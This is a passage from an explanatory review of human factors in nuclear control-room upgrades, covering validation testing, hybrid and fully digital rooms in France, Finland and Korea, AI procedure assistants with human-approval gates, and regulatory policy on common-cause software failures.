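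*A graded approach to the human factors validation of turbine control system* (Braarud, Svengren and colleagues, 2019) covers turbine-control upgrades at four reactor units on three Duke Energy sites. The validation again used targeted scenarios, expert observers, simple rating scales and crew interviews. The scores and the observers' comments were consistent, and Duke's project and operations managers considered the discrepancies it identified relevant and dealt with them satisfactorily.

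The managers' response suggests that the test found things worth fixing, but it can't show what the test missed. Much the same team worked on the 2018 validation, which was probably part of the same series, so the two publications shouldn't count as fully independent evidence. Both also concern turbine controls, which are less critical than reactor protection. A brief test with few participants may be reasonable for those controls but inadequate for a whole new control room.

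### Testing before the design is finished

A late test finds faults when they are most expensive to fix. *Formative Evaluation for Optimal Upgrades in Nuclear Power Plant Control Rooms* therefore proposes additional tests at three points in the design. When the work is about 30 percent complete, operators comment on still pictures of the screens. At 70 percent, they use a working prototype, and testers can begin to measure performance. At 100 percent, a crew can do a full rehearsal for the final validation, though a project may skip the rehearsal if earlier results were good enough.

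Mortenson and Boring's *Performance Shaping Factors as Operator Performance Measures for Validation* describes an example of an early test, a workshop for Duke's Robinson plant. On the first day, a crew used a simulator of the existing turbine controls to start up the turbine and handle a steam generator tube leak, a rapid cut in power, and some minor faults. On the second day, they went through the same four scenarios with pictures of the new screens, which they could page through but not operate. They thought aloud, and the vendor's engineer and the screen designers were there to explain the new system.

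This kind of test can show that operators expect a reading on a different page, or that a step in the old procedure has no equivalent in the new system. At that stage, designers can fix these problems by redrawing a picture. The test can't show how fast a crew would respond, because the second day's screens didn't react to anything.

Boring and Lau want regulators to give such tests some weight in licensing. They suggest borrowing the *safety case* from British regulation. In a safety case, a company sets out its safety requirements, the evidence, and the argument that connects them. Results from each stage would show how the design improved and why the designers chose one option over another. The final validation would still take place, but the licensing decision would depend on it less.

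Early results need careful use, however, because the design has changed since the tests. Boring cites the human factors researcher Robert Fuld, who objected that one set of test results may not apply to every later situation, and suggests that more frequent, earlier tests might generalize better. They would if they covered more crews and situations, but a success with a prototype that is 70 percent complete may not carry over to the finished system if, for example, designers have since added forty alarms. Boring and Lau accept that early evidence should generally count for less. The NRC also recommends tests during design, but keeps them separate from validation because they have a different purpose.

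A late test will also rarely stop a project, because by then the utility has bought the equipment, trained its operators and booked the shutdown in which to install it. Boring and Lau worry that at this point engineers may use human factors specialists to "rubber stamp" a design instead of improving it.

The turbine-control validations fit this objection, since the 2018 test led to a list of corrections and a recommendation to continue. They also fit a more favorable explanation, which is that earlier expert reviews and studies with operators had already removed the worst faults. A handful of successful projects can't settle which explanation is right. It would help to know how often validations fail a pass/fail criterion, and whether designs without early testing fail more often.

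A late test can still affect a project without stopping it. If a crew fails a pass/fail criterion, the applicant has to correct the problem and show that the correction works, which may delay the installation. The applicant may therefore choose the quickest fix, such as adding a warning to the procedure. This is much cheaper than redesigning a screen, but the operator then has to remember the warning under pressure.

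Staged testing also uses up crews, because the NRC's guide excludes people who took part in earlier evaluations from the final validation. If a plant with six crews uses one at each of the three design stages and another for the pilot, only two remain. If both pass, the upper bound on the failure rate is 78 percent, compared with 39 percent if all six were tested and passed. The early tests are probably still worth doing, since neither figure is low enough to show that failures are rare, and removing a fault early protects every crew that would otherwise have encountered it. A utility with several similar plants can also use operators from one plant for the early tests at another.

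## Upgrading a working control room in stages

Owners try to install new controls during refueling outages, when the reactor is off anyway. Replacing everything may take several outages, and between them the crew runs the plant from a hybrid control room. In *Developing a Human Factors Engineering Program Plan and End State Vision*, Joe, Hanes and Kovesdi (2018) expect some plants to use a hybrid room on the way to a fully digital one and others to choose a hybrid as their final design.

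Many hybrid rooms came about without an overall plan. According to *Requirements for Control Room Computer-Based Procedures for use in Hybrid Control Rooms*, plants typically replace aging analog equipment with digital equipment that does the same job. The room stays mostly analog, with what *Demonstration and Evaluation of the Human-Technology Integration Guidance for Plant Modernization* (Spielman, Mohon and colleagues, 2022) calls "isolated pockets" of digital equipment, such as a process computer or digital recorders. These often come from different vendors, so each may have its own colors and menus.

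Operators in a partly upgraded control room have to remember which systems they control with a switch and which with a screen, and they may need to combine readings from both. But in simulator tests described in *A comparison study of operator preference and performance*, operators started up the turbine several minutes faster with digital controls than with analog ones, with no significant difference in workload or situation awareness.

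### Five ways to phase an upgrade

The NRC's review guide, NUREG-0711, compares five ways of carrying out an upgrade and sets review criteria for control room changes.

| Approach | Advantage | Hazard | What the NRC asks of the owner |
|---|---|---|---|
| Many small changes | Little disruption | Inconsistent controls, several ways to do the same thing, too little training | Keep old and new equipment consistent, and make only changes that meet a clear need |
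| One large outage | No interim stages to analyze or train for | Operators return to a very different control room | Train everyone before restart |
| Several outages | Operators can learn on less critical systems first | Tasks split between old and new equipment | Analyze each interim stage, and write procedures and training for it |
| Old and new equipment both working | The old equipment serves as a backup | Two readings for one parameter, clutter, crew members with different preferences | Resolve conflicts between readings, alarms and controls |
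| New equipment in place but not yet working | Operators get used to seeing it | Someone tries to use a dead panel | Mark clearly that it does not work |

The guide doesn't estimate how often these problems occur, but they could cause errors. If one screen shows open valves in red and another shows them in green, a hurried operator may mistake a closed valve for an open one.

A split task also takes longer. In the invented plant from the earlier examples, an interim stage might put the backup pump's start button on a new screen and leave its valve switch on an old panel across the room. The operator would have to start the pump, walk over to open the valve and walk back to check the flow. The NRC says nobody should have to use both old and new equipment for different parts of the same task.

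An interim stage may last for a whole refueling cycle, so the owner has to treat it almost as a separate control room. The owner has to update the estimates of human error and, if the affected tasks have a large enough effect on risk, validate the temporary arrangement. Making all the changes in a single large outage avoids this work, but operators then have to learn everything at once.

Old and new instruments can disagree even when both are working. Suppose a procedure requires the crew to act when a tank falls below 50 percent. The old gauge reads 49, while the new screen, which averages several transmitters, reads 52. Two operators looking at different instruments could reach different decisions. Parallel controls raise a similar problem, and the NRC suggests a selector switch that lets only one of them operate the equipment at a time.

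According to the guide, an advantage is that the old equipment remains available in an emergency, because research has found that people under stress often prefer what they know. But operators who then use the old panels will get little emergency practice with the new ones, and they will need that practice if the owner later removes the old equipment.

After any of these upgrades, the NRC wants the owner to monitor startup and early operation for "negative transfer", in which a habit that worked on the old equipment causes an error on the new.

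### New systems beside old panels at Beznau

The Beznau plant in Switzerland has two 350-megawatt pressurized-water reactors that began operating around 1970. Its owner kept the analog boards and added three computer systems designed by Westinghouse: graphic displays, an alarm system and computerized emergency procedures. Roth and O'Hara (2002), in *Integrating Digital and Conventional Human-System Interfaces*, studied how five crews worked with all three in 1997. By then, the operators had used the graphic displays for several years.

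Each crew trained for a week on a full-scope simulator in Pennsylvania. An observer typically watched on the third and fourth days and could usually interview the crew for an hour at the end of each day. The scenarios were a broken steam line, a ruptured steam generator tube, a small leak of reactor coolant and a loss of all feedwater. In one run, the instructors switched off the computers partway through, and the crews changed to paper procedures and analog gauges with little difficulty.

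The study didn't time or score the crews. The scenarios were fairly simple, the software still had faults, and the operators were new to two of the three systems. The results are therefore better evidence of how the work changed than of how much performance improved. The operators did not want to go back to the old arrangement.

The computerized procedures changed the supervisor's job most. The supervisor now saw each reading on a screen, with an assessment of whether the step was satisfied, instead of asking the board operators for it. The software also monitored the critical safety functions in the background. Supervisors said this made them faster and more accurate. Speed matters after a tube ruptures in a steam generator. The plant's managers wanted crews to equalize the pressure on the generator's two sides within twenty minutes.

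Board operators no longer had to fetch readings, so they could watch the plant. The managers told them to monitor the new alarms after a trip. If an automatic safety system failed to start, the operators were to start it by hand without asking the supervisor. The supervisor and the board operators now worked in parallel, using different sources of information. This gave the crew a better chance of catching a mistake, but only if its members told one another what they had found.

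In one crew, the supervisor remained unaware of a broken steam line for the whole scenario. The board operators had noticed the break early and closed the valves that isolated it, so the readings were normal by the time he reached the step that checked for one. The shift engineer, whose role was like that of an American shift technical advisor, arrived later and worked out what had happened from the alarm history and the boards.

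With paper procedures, the constant questions and answers had kept everyone informed. Now supervisors had to make a conscious effort to talk. One read out every main step, while others announced only the important ones. One supervisor began stating the problem, the plan and the current goal in his own words, which his crew thought worked better. Several crews said communication was poor at the start of the week but no longer a problem by the fourth day.

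Most board operators thought their understanding of the plant had improved, though a couple found it harder to keep up with the supervisor. Supervisors generally thought their awareness had improved too. These opinions may not be fully reliable, since one supervisor had missed a broken steam line.

### When the software was wrong

Roth and O'Hara saw three cases in which the computerized procedure pointed to an inappropriate action. In one, the crew was not allowed to cool the reactor by more than 55 degrees an hour. The software's average for the past hour was within that limit, so it indicated that the crew should cool the plant further. The board operators looked at a shorter period, saw a rate above 60 and persuaded the supervisor to wait.

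Averaging over a long period can hide a recent change. If a plant's temperature held steady for half an hour and then fell at 62 degrees an hour for the next half hour, the average cooling rate over the full hour would be only 31 degrees an hour.

The crews caught the problem in all three cases, and in two of them someone other than the supervisor noticed it. But the training instructor said other crews had followed the software's cooling instruction, which he considered wrong. The three cases show the value of having people who use other instruments and feel free to question an instruction, but they aren't evidence that crews will usually catch such errors.

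### What operators lost with the alarm tiles

A conventional alarm panel consists of tiles, each engraved with one message and fixed in place. Beznau's new panel had 254 windows that could display about 6,000 different messages. These messages gave more detail than the tiles, such as which instrument channel had failed.

However, experienced operators often recognized an alarm by its position instead of reading the tile. The designers tried to preserve this by assigning each window to one plant function, but a window had to cover about 24 messages on average. An operator could use its position to tell roughly where the trouble was, but had to read the text to learn what was wrong. After a trip, many windows could light up at once, and a more important message might replace one that nobody had read yet.

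The official purpose of the tiles was to announce faults, and a designer who considered only that purpose would have thought the new panel replaced them completely. The designer would have had to watch operators work, or ask them, to learn that they also used the tiles as a map. Roth and O'Hara expected operators to recognize the new windows faster with practice, and suggested colors or symbols as other ways to identify an alarm without reading it.

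Beznau had kept its original alarm tiles. It also had a third alarm system, a chronological list. Operators preferred the list on ordinary days because it covered more of the small faults, but in an emergency it grew too long to use.

### Finding the right screen

The NRC's *Site Visit #1* describes the work of finding and arranging pages at a non-U.S. hybrid control room with more than 1,100 displays. Operators changed displays an estimated 20 to 25 times in eleven hours, or 50 to 60 times on a busy shift. Even at the higher rate, they made only about one change every eleven minutes.

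The number of changes doesn't show how difficult some of them were. Operators sometimes had to look up a component's identification number on a paper diagram before they could find an unfamiliar page. They also avoided the light pen used to select items on the screen, because it needed a steady hand and sometimes misfired. They generally preferred to walk to another screen that had a dedicated button for the page they wanted.

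In an emergency, operators may not search for a graph at all. At Beznau, reaching the right one could take four or five clicks, which operators considered too long when the plant was changing quickly. They set up their screens at the start of a session and rarely changed them afterward. One screen could hold two windows with four graphs each, and each graph could plot four readings, for a total of 32. These graphs were useful but hard to see from a distance. One crew turned the thin lines for the actual and target temperatures into solid areas of red and blue, so that the gap between them was visible across the room.

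Setting up screens in advance saves time, but operators have to choose the readings before they know what will go wrong. Beznau's owner was therefore creating icons that would bring up the graphs for a particular kind of emergency with one click.

### Planning the finished room first

Researchers at Idaho National Laboratory advise owners to design the finished control room before replacing parts of the existing one. *Human Factors and Modeling Methods in the Development of Control Room Modernization* (Hugo, Slay and Hernandez, 2016) describes such a plan for the Palo Verde plant in Arizona. The plan would remove analog controls that the new software duplicated, except those needed as backups. This would prevent confusion over which control to use and free up space for screens.

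The plan also requires each new display to be near the remaining gauges that operators use with it, rather than wherever an old gauge has left a gap. At each stopping point, the room must be acceptable to operate until the next phase, even if the layout is less than ideal. That protects the crew if the next phase is late. Because screens become obsolete much sooner than analog gauges, the plan describes what the room should do and leaves the choice of products open.

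The Idaho researchers tested the layout on a glass-top simulator, where they could rearrange the control boards without cutting any metal. Palo Verde's operators and engineers first walked through procedures using still pictures of the old and modernized boards. The researchers then connected the plant's simulator and tried working prototypes of the new screens among the old controls. They also built three-dimensional models of the room at different phases of the upgrade. Such tools work well for testing layout, but they are less reliable for judging how easy a physical switch will be to use, given the trouble that instructors had with the NRC's glass-top panels.

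#### Limerick

Constellation is making a more critical upgrade at its Limerick plant in Pennsylvania, where it is replacing the analog systems that shut down the reactor and start emergency cooling. *Safety-Related Instrumentation and Control Upgrade Pilot Project* (Kovesdi, Hunton and colleagues, 2023) describes the planning and analysis that Idaho's researchers did with the company.

The team first used industry incident databases and interviews with Limerick's operators, trainers and engineers to choose scenarios that the upgrade would affect. Licensed operators then ran scenarios on the plant's training simulator with the existing controls, while the researchers watched and discussed with them where automation could help.

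At a second workshop, in Idaho, operators saw still pictures of the proposed screens beside their current control boards. They talked through their goals, decisions and actions for each task. Seeing the two layouts together helped them identify information that the new screens needed and procedures that would have to change. The team selected the tasks most important to safety for a later comparison of the time each required with the time available. It found no need to fundamentally change control room staffing or qualifications.

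The team also wrote a style guide so that the safety and non-safety screens would look alike and keep the plant's existing conventions for colors, labels and grouping. The team designed the upgrade to work on its own in the current control room, but placed the new workstations where they would not obstruct later changes.

Kovesdi and colleagues report that it helped to involve people from several disciplines early. They could choose scenarios, spot conflicts between design goals and arrange simulator time before these matters delayed the project. Early work was especially useful at Limerick because Constellation was using a licensing route that allows the NRC to approve a design before factory testing. The people who ran the program drew this lesson before crews had validated the finished design, so it is better evidence about how to organize the planning than about how well operators will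 perform with the new screens.

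## Fully computerized control rooms in service in France, Korea and Finland

In 1982, Électricité de France (EDF), which runs France's nuclear plants, chose a fully computerized control room over a hybrid one for its next series of reactors, the N4. Crews would sit at workstations and use screens for almost everything, including responding to accidents. Plants in South Korea and Finland later adopted fully digital control rooms. Crews in these rooms can follow their procedures on a screen, so their work depends partly on how much of each step the software does.

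### From a page on a screen to automatic execution

Suppose the emergency procedure at the invented plant from the earlier examples contains this step: "Check that the backup feedwater flow is above 50 liters a second. If it is not, start the backup pump." The table shows how the step might work at three levels of computerization.

| Level | What the software does | What the operator does | What the operator still has to check |
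|---|---|---|---|
| Page on a screen | Shows the text | Finds the flow reading, compares it with 50 and starts the pump | That it is the right reading and the right pump, and that water then flows |
| Live data and evaluation | Shows a flow of 0, marks the step "not satisfied" and points to the next action | Agrees or disagrees, and starts the pump | That the flow meter works and the step fits the situation |
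| Automatic execution | Reads the flow, starts the pump and goes to the next step | Authorizes the sequence, watches it and stops it if necessary | That starting the pump is safe, and that it has restored the flow |

At the higher levels, the operator spends less time finding and comparing numbers but still has to judge whether the step makes sense. If the flow meter is stuck at 60, the software will mark the step as satisfied while the steam generators run dry. The operator can notice that the generators' water level is still falling, but only by looking beyond the procedure page.

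The N4 procedures fall between the second and third levels. Peyrouton, Guillas and Nougaret explain in *La salle de commande du palier N4* that each procedure is an interactive flowchart. The computer can check the operator's answer at each step against plant data. It also preselects the next command, but the operator has to confirm it by hand. Operators may override the computer when they know something it can't measure, and the line to the next step then turns red.

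In an accident, the operator works through the flowchart once, and the computer then keeps checking the path and warns the operator if the plant's state changes. With paper procedures, the operator has to keep going back through the flowchart to detect such a change.

Peyrouton and colleagues, who worked for EDF, say that operators valued these checks as protection against misreading a step or pressing the wrong key. A 2016 study by Lin, Hsieh and colleagues offers some outside support for this. *Initial Operating Experiences in a Digital Control Room* (Koskinen, Laarni and colleagues, 2024) cites it as finding that people took wrong actions less often with computerized procedures than with paper ones.

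### France's N4 plants

EDF connected the four N4 units, at Chooz and Civaux, to the grid between August 1996 and December 1999. Techniques de l'Ingénieur's *Feedback from computerized plants* calls their fully computerized control system a world first. The system took about fifteen years to develop, according to Nuclear Engineering International.

For earlier control rooms, EDF had used full-size static mock-ups to decide where to put the controls. A static model couldn't show how crews would work with changing screens, so EDF built a simulator that combined the new workstations with a software model of an older 1,300-megawatt plant. EDF ran five rounds of tests between 1987 and 1996. Ergonomists and operating specialists observed the crews in scenarios that included startup from cold shutdown, full-power operation, accidents and night work.

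The finished room has four identical workstations, two for the operators and two for supervisors or the safety engineer. Each has three graphic screens, three touchscreens and four alarm screens. The crew can call up about 800 pages for operating the plant, 4,000 procedure pages, 4,300 alarm sheets and 10,000 data sheets on individual pumps, valves and sensors. A large wall display gives everyone the same overview, and an auxiliary panel with conventional controls serves as a backup.

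The screens at Chooz and Civaux show whether a valve is open or closed, not just the command sent to it, which avoids the fault in the relief valve light at Three Mile Island. EDF kept its crew organization and used about as much automation as in its 1,300-megawatt plants, so experience at the two sites is mainly evidence about the interface, not about giving automation a larger role.

#### What crews found

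Peyrouton and colleagues concluded that more than twenty reactor-years of operation had confirmed the design. Operators liked working seated and particularly liked the wall display. They also liked the alarm sheets, which put the cause of an alarm, the response and the necessary controls on one page. EDF based these findings on observations at the plants and on a simulator, but the paper gives no error counts or response times, so it is better evidence that operators accepted the room than that they made fewer mistakes.

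The Institute for Radiological Protection and Nuclear Safety (IRSN), which then advised the French regulator, had found more serious problems when it reviewed the first operating cycle at Chooz. As IRSN (2018) recalls, crews struggled to form an overall picture of the reactor and monitor its condition. Some periodic tests that took ten minutes at other French plants could take up to three hours, because operators needed so many steps to set up the readings they had to watch.

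The screens also limited what operators noticed. Plant information was spread over several levels of pages, so an operator would see a reading drift only if the right page was open at the time. The early software had no pages designed for general monitoring, and operators relied mainly on alarms. This went against how experienced operators normally work. Studies in the 1980s of refineries, cement works and steel plants, described in IRSN's *Prise en compte des facteurs organisationnels et humains lors de la conception*, found that operators try to anticipate where a process is heading and act before an alarm sounds.

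Peyrouton and colleagues acknowledge many of the same difficulties and add that operators had trouble relating their place in a procedure to what they were trying to achieve. An operator can follow each step of a flowchart correctly and still lose track of its purpose.

Nine years of simulator tests did not prevent these problems, even though the scenarios included normal operation. One possible reason is that long routine jobs, such as periodic tests and shift handovers, are hard to fit into a simulator scenario. IRSN attributed some of the problems to a lack of tools designed for those jobs.

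#### What EDF changed

EDF installed version 7 of the control system between 2005 and 2007. The new version improved the alarms, simplified how operators found information and made the procedures for normal operation more flexible. It also added more summary pages, which bring together the readings needed for a particular job.

EDF evaluated the new version in 2013. Its staff and human factors specialists watched fifteen shifts at Chooz and Civaux, and one crew ran three emergency scenarios that EDF had used to test version 6. IRSN was broadly satisfied with the method and the results, and judged that operators could now form an overall picture and anticipate problems. But IRSN doesn't give version 7 times for the tests that had previously taken three hours, and one crew is too few to show that emergency performance had improved.

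Some problems remained. EDF had planned to link the control system to the software that tracked equipment locked out for maintenance, but the screens didn't always match the actual lockouts, so EDF abandoned the link. Abandoning it left a permanent alarm for a computer fault, and operators had to consult other sources to make sure the computer hadn't really failed. One crew told IRSN that when another alarm signaled disagreeing sensors, they had to search through eleven pages to identify them.

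The graphs used for regular checks covered only thirty minutes. If a tank loses 1 percent of its level every hour, a thirty-minute graph shows a drop of half a percent, which is easy to miss. On the two-hour graph that IRSN suggested, the drop would be 2 percent.

EDF also took months to check and requalify a modified computerized procedure. Every maintenance outage is different, so operators need modified instructions. The plants therefore changed only the paper version, and operators lost the computer's automatic checks. IRSN agreed that the requalification was important but thought EDF should look for ways to shorten it.

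In 2018, EDF planned to install version 8 between 2021 and 2024. It would show when each alarm had appeared and make past readings easier to reach. EDF also wanted to correct some overly sensitive controls, because operators' adjustments with them had occasionally taken the reactor outside its operating limits.

A poor screen can hide a fault for a long time. At Civaux in 2010, the fire protection for some transformers remained in the wrong configuration for a month, and IRSN found that faulty screen pages and operating documents had contributed. Conventional control rooms have had similar problems. At Fessenheim in 2009, a display could show only five readings at once, while the operating document required the crew to monitor fourteen sensors. Neither event had serious consequences, and individual cases can't show which kind of control room has more faults.

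France's nuclear safety authority and IRSN drew on their reviews of the N4 and then the EPR, a newer and larger reactor, in joint recommendations for new plants published in 2017. Like the NRC's review guide, the recommendations rely on experience at existing plants and call for validation before the new plant starts operating. IRSN also recommends observing crews during and after commissioning so that the owner can correct problems that the earlier tests missed.

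### Operators' first year at Olkiluoto 3

Koskinen and colleagues did this kind of follow-up at a Finnish unit that entered service in spring 2023. They don't name the unit, but only Olkiluoto 3, an EPR, fits the description. In autumn 2023, three researchers used the plant's simulator to go through the control room interfaces with two experienced trainers. The researchers also reviewed records of the earlier validation. In December, they sent a sixty-question survey to the unit's thirty operators, and twenty-six replied.

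The operators were generally satisfied. They thought the control room helped them understand the plant, follow their colleagues' work and coordinate with one another. Like the N4 room, it has large shared displays, which the operators said they used actively. They reported little trouble with seeing only a small part of the plant at a time, one of the main difficulties at Chooz. The designers had already added screens to the workstations in response to operating experience, and the operators had carefully chosen which pages to keep open.

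The biggest surprise was that the operators preferred paper procedures. The unit has both paper and computerized versions, and each operator may choose. Operators said paper was easier to annotate and navigate, especially during long, complicated tasks, and they had trained with it on the simulator. The computerized procedures also sometimes failed to open or scroll properly, and they took up a screen that operators wanted for plant information.

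The survey can't separate these reasons. If software faults were the main problem, operators may change their minds once the faults are fixed. If they mainly wanted to keep the screen free, the plant may need another display. N4 crews, by contrast, normally use computerized procedures whenever the computer system is available, except when a maintenance outage needs modified instructions that exist only on paper. Their use of computerized procedures therefore doesn't show that they would choose them over paper.

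The interfaces and procedures at the Finnish unit are in English, but the crews speak Finnish. Only a few operators thought this had caused misunderstandings. Some operators wanted better alarm management, simpler access to data, a different arrangement of the telephones, or repairs to a camera system.

According to the trainers, some human factors problems didn't come up in the validation tests and appeared only once the plant was in service. Koskinen and colleagues explain that validation concentrates on incidents and accidents, while monitoring in service mainly covers normal work. The results still depend on operators' opinions. In the NRC-funded experiments described earlier, people sometimes gave higher ratings to an interface on which they performed worse, so satisfaction at Olkiluoto doesn't show that errors are rare. Koskinen and colleagues recommend interviews and simulator experiments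 to find out how crews share information.

### Counting errors in Korea's digital control rooms

Researchers in South Korea have collected more direct evidence. The APR1400, a 1,400-megawatt Korean reactor, first entered service at Shin-Kori Unit 3, and the United Arab Emirates later built four at Barakah. Its control room has a large shared display, soft controls, computerized procedures and an advanced alarm system. A separate safety console provides backup controls.

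The first risk assessment for Shin-Kori 3 took its estimates of how likely crews were to diagnose a problem in time from a curve that American analysts had drawn up decades earlier for analog control rooms. Researchers doubted that the curve still applied, so the Korea Atomic Energy Research Institute began collecting data from licensed APR1400 crews during their regular simulator training. It gathered 44,585 data points between January 2017 and June 2019.

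The researchers divide each emergency procedure into small tasks, such as reading a value or operating a valve. They use video recordings, computer logs and plant readings to check whether the crew did each task correctly. Other experts then review every error. The error probability for a task is the number of errors divided by the number of times crews had to perform it.

The institute had earlier collected similar data on simulators of conventional control rooms, so analysts can compare the two. They have to compare each kind of task separately, because a digital room may make values easier to read but the right control harder to find. They also have to count how often crews correct their mistakes, because digital crews could make fewer errors but leave more of them uncorrected. In an invented example, analog crews make ten errors in a thousand tasks and leave three uncorrected, while digital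 crews make six and leave four uncorrected. That might happen if operators at separate workstations are less likely to see a colleague select the wrong pump.

Even a large data set may contain few errors for any one type of task. The institute used 21 types of task in its earlier work on conventional rooms. If the APR1400 data were spread evenly over the same number, each type would have about 2,100 data points. At a true error rate of one in a thousand, analysts would expect only about two errors per type. If they found exactly two, the 95% range for the error rate would run from about one in 9,000 to one in 300, so only a large difference between analog and digital rooms would be clear.

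*NuHF-Claw* (Xiao, Tong and colleagues, 2026) reports that human error incidents fell from 49 to 41 percent with the move to digital control rooms. If these figures are the share of incidents caused by human error, they don't show that people made fewer mistakes. Suppose people cause 49 incidents at an analog plant and equipment causes 51. If people also cause 49 at a digital plant but equipment causes 71, the human share falls to 41 percent without any improvement in human performance.

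#### Interface faults in Chinese event reports

Reports from operating plants avoid one weakness of simulator data, which is that crews in training expect something to go wrong. In *Quantifying Interface-Procedure Coupling Risks in Digital Nuclear Control Rooms*, Xiao, Xia and colleagues (2026) studied formal event reports from several Chinese nuclear plants from 2021 to 2025. They looked for interface faults, such as unclear labels or misleading valve indications, and procedure problems, such as missed steps or incomplete instructions.

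The table gives the numbers for 47 less serious events, calculated from the published percentages.

| | Procedure problem | No procedure problem |
|---|---|---|
| Interface fault | 18 | 2 |
| No interface fault | 20 | 7 |

Eighteen of the twenty events with an interface fault also had a procedure problem. If a valve symbol points the wrong way, for example, an operator can follow a correct instruction and still leave the valve in the wrong position.

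Xiao and colleagues conclude that an interface fault "more than doubles the likelihood" of a procedure problem, based on an odds ratio of 2.35 for their full set of events. But an odds ratio exaggerates the difference in likelihood when the outcome is common. In the table, 90 percent of events with an interface fault had a procedure problem, compared with 74 percent of the others, so the likelihood was only about 1.2 times as high. The odds ratio for these events is 3.2, with an approximate 95 percent range of 0.6 to 17, so chance could explain the difference.

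The published totals are also inconsistent. The study's stated total is 59 events, but its nine serious and 47 less serious events add up to 56, and its yearly figures for the less serious events add up to 50. Because the reports cover only cases where something went wrong, they can't show how often operators make mistakes or whether analog rooms would have had fewer. They are more useful for identifying what designers should fix, such as similar names for different systems.

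### AI systems that guide or carry out procedures

Since 2025, a group led from Tsinghua University in Beijing has proposed using AI to help with procedures. It has tested its systems on simulators of Chinese high-temperature gas-cooled reactors, with graduate students instead of licensed operators.

*AutoGraph* (Xiao, Tong and colleagues, 2025) describes software that finds readings on the control room screens. The researchers built a map of some of the screens by hand from recordings of where people clicked. When the software is told to check a pressure, it looks up the reading on the map and clicks through the menus to reach it.

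Six students and the software worked through five sets of instructions with 29 checks in all. The software was faster in every comparison, and the difference was statistically significant. This is an advantage for a tedious task, but the students also had to mark a paper card before and after each action to avoid missing a step. Every instruction named both the reading and the expected value, so nobody had to diagnose a fault or decide which procedure to use. The software didn't operate any plant equipment.

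The students made two errors on one check that required them to confirm a pressure of 7,018,684 pascals. Xiao and colleagues then used a computer model of human performance to estimate the probability of an error on that check, and got 0.8 percent. If each of the six students did the check once, the observed error rate was 33 percent, about forty times as high. The error rate of six hurried students is a poor guide to that of licensed crews, and the researchers picked this check because errors had occurred, but the result still gives little reason to trust the model's estimate.

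NuHF-Claw, the group's 2026 system, is meant to guide operators through a whole procedure. One program uses plant data to identify what has gone wrong, and AutoGraph finds the necessary controls. The system simulates an operator to estimate how long each task will take, and a large language model, the kind of AI behind chatbots, helps estimate the risk of human error. If the estimated risk is high, a "safety gate" limits the system to suggesting an action, which a person must approve.

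Xiao and colleagues tested NuHF-Claw on a reactor shutdown. They report recruiting three graduate students but later refer to six participants. The system correctly identified an electrical fault, found the controls named in the procedure and flagged a navigation sequence that required eleven consecutive interactions. The researchers say its predictions of task times and workload closely matched the students' actual times and their answers to a workload questionnaire.

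These results concern the system's predictions. Xiao and colleagues report no comparison of people's performance with and without the assistant. They say the experiment showed the assistant could limit unsafe recommendations, but they don't report how many it produced or how many the safety gate stopped.

The assistant may also be too slow. Xiao and colleagues describe the risk assessment as working in real time, but the language model can take up to 150 seconds to process a complex situation. In the feedwater example, an operator could have started the pump before the assessment was ready. A more informative test would give licensed crews the same emergencies with and without the assistant, and include some in which its advice is wrong.

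## Operators as the backup when digital safety systems fail together

France's N4 control rooms have an auxiliary panel with conventional controls, and Korea's APR1400 has a separate safety console, which crews would need if the digital systems stopped working. The most serious case is a software error that disables every channel of the protection system at once, because the crew may then have to shut the reactor down and start emergency cooling by hand. US regulators have accepted manual action as a backup since the 1990s, as long as the operators have enough time and can trust their readings and controls.

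### Why another channel doesn't help

Redundant channels work well against faults that appear at different times. Wyman and Johnson point out in *Defense Against Common-Mode Failures in Protection System Design* that hardware failures are often spread out in time even when they have a common cause. If damp air corrodes four transmitters, one will probably fail first, and technicians may find the cause before the others fail. A software error is in all four channels from the start and stays hidden until the plant produces the inputs that trigger it.

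Suppose the invented plant from the earlier examples has software that starts the backup feedwater pump when the water in the steam generators gets too low. To guard against broken sensors, the program rejects any reading that changes implausibly fast, and the screens keep showing the last value it accepted. One day the main pumps stop, and the level falls faster than the programmer thought possible. All four channels reject their correct readings, as would a fifth running the same program. None votes to start the backup pump, and the screens still show a normal level.

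Testing can rule out such errors only in very simple equipment. Under the criteria in *Branch Technical Position 7-19* (2024), which NRC staff use to review this kind of failure, an applicant that relies on testing alone has to try every possible combination and sequence of inputs. A device with thirty on-off inputs has about 1.07 billion combinations. A machine running a million tests a second would try them all in about eighteen minutes, but it would need more than 36,000 years to try every sequence of just two combinations.

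A shared fault can also start equipment that nobody needs. Digital upgrades make this harder to predict because they often connect functions that used to have separate hardware, so one faulty controller or network may affect several systems.

### Looking for a way around the failure

Engineers look for these weaknesses with a diversity and defense-in-depth analysis. Diversity means doing the same job in different ways, for example with software and with relays. Defense in depth means using several layers of protection so that one failure doesn't defeat them all. *Method for Performing Diversity and Defense-in-Depth Analyses of Reactor Protection Systems* (Preckshot, 1994) describes a way to do this analysis for computer-based systems.

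The analyst divides the system into blocks, such as a computer, a network or a software routine, so that a fault in one should not spread to the others. The analyst then assumes that all copies of a block fail together and checks what would still protect the plant in each accident in its safety report. In the feedwater example, the block is the routine that rejects fast-changing readings. If the normal feedwater controls use the same routine, the analyst must assume they fail too.

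Sometimes the plant can tolerate the failure. For events likely to happen during a plant's life, the NRC accepts the failure if the cooling circuit stays intact and any radiation release stays within 10 percent of the dose guideline. For rarer accidents, the release may reach the full guideline, but the containment must also hold.

If the plant can't tolerate the failure, the applicant can build channels that work differently from one another, or rely on a backup outside the failed system. The backup may be an existing system, a new automatic one or an operator. Backup equipment doesn't have to meet the standards for safety equipment if it is good enough to work reliably in the emergency. But buying it from a different vendor isn't enough if the same power supply or maintenance tool could disable both systems.

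### From the 1993 policy to the current one

Concern about safety systems failing together is older than digital protection systems. In 1969, the Atomic Energy Commission, the NRC's predecessor, asked reactor manufacturers to check their designs for shared failures. By the early 1990s, companies were designing reactors with far more software, and NRC staff proposed a policy in SECY-93-087, a paper to the agency's commissioners. The commissioners approved part of the policy and rejected part in July 1993, according to the NRC's *Relevant Text from the Staff Requirement Memorandum to SECY-93-087*.

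Benner and Arndt recall in *How the NRC modernized its digital I&C infrastructure* that the NRC staff had recommended treating a digital common-cause failure as possible but unlikely. The commissioners decided to treat it as a "beyond-design-basis" event, one too unlikely for the basic design to have to cover fully. Applicants still had to show that the plant could cope, but they could use realistic assumptions instead of pessimistic ones. This can give operators more time in the analysis. For example, steam generators take longer to run dry if the analyst assumes that they start at their usual water level instead of the lowest permitted one.

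In May 2023, the commissioners approved a revised policy based on the staff paper SECY-22-0076. *Revision of Policy on Potential Common-Cause Failures* (Veil, 2023) contains the final text, and the 2024 guide puts it into practice. The policy still has four points.

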